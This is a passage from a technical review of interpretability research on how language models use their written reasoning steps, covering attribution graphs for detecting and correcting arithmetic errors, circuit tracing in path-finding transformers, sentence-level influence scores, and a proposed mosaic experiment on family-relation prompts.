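where a(i) is how active feature i is. If its activity is 3 and the product of the vectors is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of j. Between tokens, the influence also passes through an attention head and depends on that head's attention weight.

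Working backwards from the most likely next tokens gives a graph that connects the words in the text to the output. For example, just before the model writes "Alice" in "Beth's mother is Alice", the graph might link "Alice" in the prompt to a feature for mothers, and that feature to the output. Zhao and colleagues built one graph for each written step, at the step's last token, and kept the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence.

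### Predicting mistakes from the graphs

The researchers reduced each graph to summary numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were linked. They trained a classifier on these numbers to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The steps came from true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

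| Steps | Graph after the step | Graph before the step | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The graphs outperformed every comparison method, though some of those methods may have been weak. Probes on the hidden states scored below 0.57 on all three sets, and on two of them the probes did best at the layer before any attention.

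The "before" column uses graphs from the end of the previous step, so they can't contain an error in a calculation the model hasn't started. They may reflect a bad choice about what to calculate next, or just the problem's difficulty.

A useful detector would also need far fewer false alarms. A threshold that caught 95% of the arithmetic mistakes also flagged 37% of the correct steps. Because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, this produced about 32 false alarms for each mistake caught.

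Zhao and colleagues describe the differences between the graphs as "structural fingerprints" of error, but the measurements of how the graphs were connected contributed least. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the measurements of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.88.

The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best method that didn't use graphs, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on true-or-false steps. Mistakes about family relationships might have different signs too, but none of the three datasets contains any.

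Even a classifier trained on families could miss a wrong relation, because the summary numbers don't include the content. The graphs for "Beth's mother is Alice" and "Beth's mother is Diana" might have the same size and density, although only one of the steps is right.

### Correcting a step by suppressing a feature

Single features have content, and the researchers corrected a mistake by changing one. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model first added 5 and 9 to get 14. It then multiplied by 7 too early, which gave 98, and ended with 105. In the graph, the researchers found an unusually active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result: 14 + 7 = 21" and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

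These are two selected cases, which Zhao and colleagues present as a proof of concept. A last-layer feature is also very close to the output, so suppressing it may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", leaving "Add" as the next most likely word. The new text could then have led the model to the right answer. The edit shows that the feature affected which operation the model wrote, but not that the feature had made the model misunderstand the brackets.

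### Merging two links in a small transformer

Path-finding comes closer to relational reasoning because each step depends on a link between two nodes. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two numbered nodes in a network. The prompt lists the network's links, then the start and end nodes.

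In one problem, the path goes from 4 to 7 through 5. The attribution graph showed the model combining the links 4–5 and 5–7 just before it wrote 5. Node 5 is the bridge entity, as Beth is between Carol and Alice. In networks with few links, the models gathered many of the relevant links in the first two layers. In denser networks, they relied more on the third layer.

The models didn't always take the links from the prompt, though. The training problems all used parts of one larger network, and the models memorised it. With a network of ten nodes, they learned the whole network before they learned to use only the links in the prompt. With 50 nodes, they sometimes wrote paths that included links from the larger network that weren't in the prompt. A language model could make the same kind of mistake with a famous family, by stating a true relation that the prompt doesn't give.

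Dai and colleagues base their account of merged links on traced graphs rather than interventions. The models also wrote the path without reasoning first, and the example covers only the choice of 5. Tracing the next choice would show whether the model reads the link from 5 to 7 again or uses information it had already gathered.

### What a replacement model may miss

Transcoders only approximate a model's feed-forward layers. Whatever they fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes, which can influence the output but have no interpretation. If the information that Beth is Alice's daughter passed through an error node, the path traced for that relation would have a gap in the middle.

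Attention heads are a bigger problem for relational reasoning. Transcoders don't replace them, and graphs of this kind normally treat attention weights as fixed, so the graphs can show what a head passed on but not why it read from that position. In the mosaic experiments on family trees, names in the keys helped the model find the right place, and names in the values supplied the answer. A graph with fixed attention can capture the role of the names in the values but not in the keys.

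Pruning can also hide redundant copies. If the model takes "Alice" partly from the prompt and partly from its own solution, each source may have only modest influence, and the pruned graph may leave one out. A researcher who then edited only the source shown in the graph might see no change in the answer.

Finally, a replacement for a model's feed-forward parts can produce the right output in a different way from the original parts. An edit is therefore stronger evidence if it has the predicted effect in the original model.

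### Scores for whole steps

Other methods score the influence of whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly have the model replace a sentence with a different one and finish the solution. A sentence is influential if the final answers change. For example, if 95 of 100 continuations reach the answer Alice with the original sentence and 60 do with a replacement, the sentence is highly influential. They also block later tokens from attending to a sentence and measure how this changes the text that follows.

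*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes the True-Thinking Score, which measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when a step is altered. It makes this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. The second comparison can reveal a step that would be enough by itself but seems unnecessary when the earlier steps make it redundant.

Dura and colleagues mention that researchers also train the model to unlearn a reasoning step, to look for influence from knowledge stored in its parameters.

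These methods can disagree about the same sentence. The table gives plausible results for "Carol's mother is Beth".

| Change | What counts as influence | Plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence and let the model continue | Different final answers | Low, because the model can find Beth again in the prompt |
| Alter the sentence and keep the later steps | A change in confidence | Low, because the next sentence still leads to Alice |
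| Stop later tokens from reading it | Different later text | High, if the next sentence takes "Beth" from here |
| Unlearn the step | A different answer after training | Low, because the parameters don't store this invented family |

A sentence can therefore score low even if the model used it, because the model may have read "Beth" there but could also have found the name elsewhere. A high score doesn't identify a relation, since "So the grandmother is Alice" would probably score highly just because it contains the answer.

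Researchers can also train a probe to predict such scores from the hidden states at each step, which avoids running hundreds of continuations. But the probe's predictions rely on the same definition of influence as the scores used to train it. The probe could also predict the scores well from a clue such as how late a step comes in the solution, without detecting how later steps use that step.

### An illustrative mosaic experiment

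A mosaic experiment could test more directly where the model gets a relation from. The illustrative design below extends the mosaics of Qin and colleagues from the prompt to the written steps. Its answers are predictions, not reported results.

The main difficulty is that a written name gives the entity away. If the solution contains "Carol's mother is Beth", later tokens can read the word "Beth" without the model having stored any relation. The written steps in this design therefore name nobody except Carol:

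"Start with Carol. Find her mother. Then find that woman's mother."

The same text follows two different families:

- First family: "Alice has daughter Beth. Diana has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol."
- Second family: "Grace has daughter Beth. Fiona has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Carol."

Carol's grandmother is Alice in the first family and Fiona in the second. The experiment has three stages:

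1. Run the model on each family followed by the written steps, and record the hidden states at every layer.
2. Build a mosaic with the family statements from one run and the written steps from the other.
3. Let the model process "Carol's grandmother is" normally, and record the probability of each name.

The prompts need the same number of tokens so that the recorded states line up. The predicted answers depend on how the model uses the two sources:

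| Statements from | Steps from | Rereads the statements | Relies on the steps | Combines both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | First family | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| First family | Second family | Alice | Fiona | Diana |
| Second family | First family | Fiona | Alice | Grace |
| Second family | Second family | Fiona | Fiona | Fiona |

The second row changes the relation stored in the steps, and the third changes the one stored in the statements. "Combines both" means that the model takes Carol's mother from the steps and that woman's mother from the statements. In the second row, the steps would give Eve, and the first family's statements give Diana as Eve's mother. Diana is the wrong answer for both families, and her name can't appear in the second family's steps, so general damage is unlikely to explain a consistent preference for her. If the model instead split its probability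 between Alice and Fiona, it would probably be drawing on two competing answers.

The model could also reach Diana by using the order in which people are mentioned. Fiona is the third person mentioned in the second family, and Diana is the third in the first. If the steps stored only the label "third person mentioned", the model would answer Diana without looking up Eve's mother. Swapping the first two statements about the second family would distinguish these explanations. Fiona would then be mentioned first, so an order label would lead to Alice, while a stored link to Eve by name would still lead to Diana.

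Two controls would show whether the model uses the written steps. In the first, the question comes straight after the statements. If the model answers equally well without the steps, it may not need them, and a harder family would make a better test. In the second, an equally long passage about the weather replaces the steps. The hidden states over that passage can also carry information about the family, so only a larger effect from the steps would be evidence that the model uses them.

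The researcher could then repeat the experiment with ordinary steps, such as "Carol's mother is Beth" in the first family and "Carol's mother is Eve" in the second. With the first family's statements and the second family's steps, Diana would be an unsurprising answer, because the model could read "Eve" and look up her mother. If the model produced Diana only in this version, it would be relying mostly on the written name. If it also produced Diana in the earlier version, the hidden states would carry the relation even when the text doesn't name Eve.

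Parts of this design have precedents in work on arithmetic. Kudo and colleagues patched hidden states while keeping the text fixed, and Zhu and colleagues replaced individual written results. In both cases, the text contained the numbers themselves, so the problem of the revealing name applies there too.

If the model always reread the statements, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model didn't generate these steps and instructions such as "Find her mother" may not lead it to identify anyone until it reaches the question. When it writes its own solutions, it could still store relations that this text never prompted it to work out.
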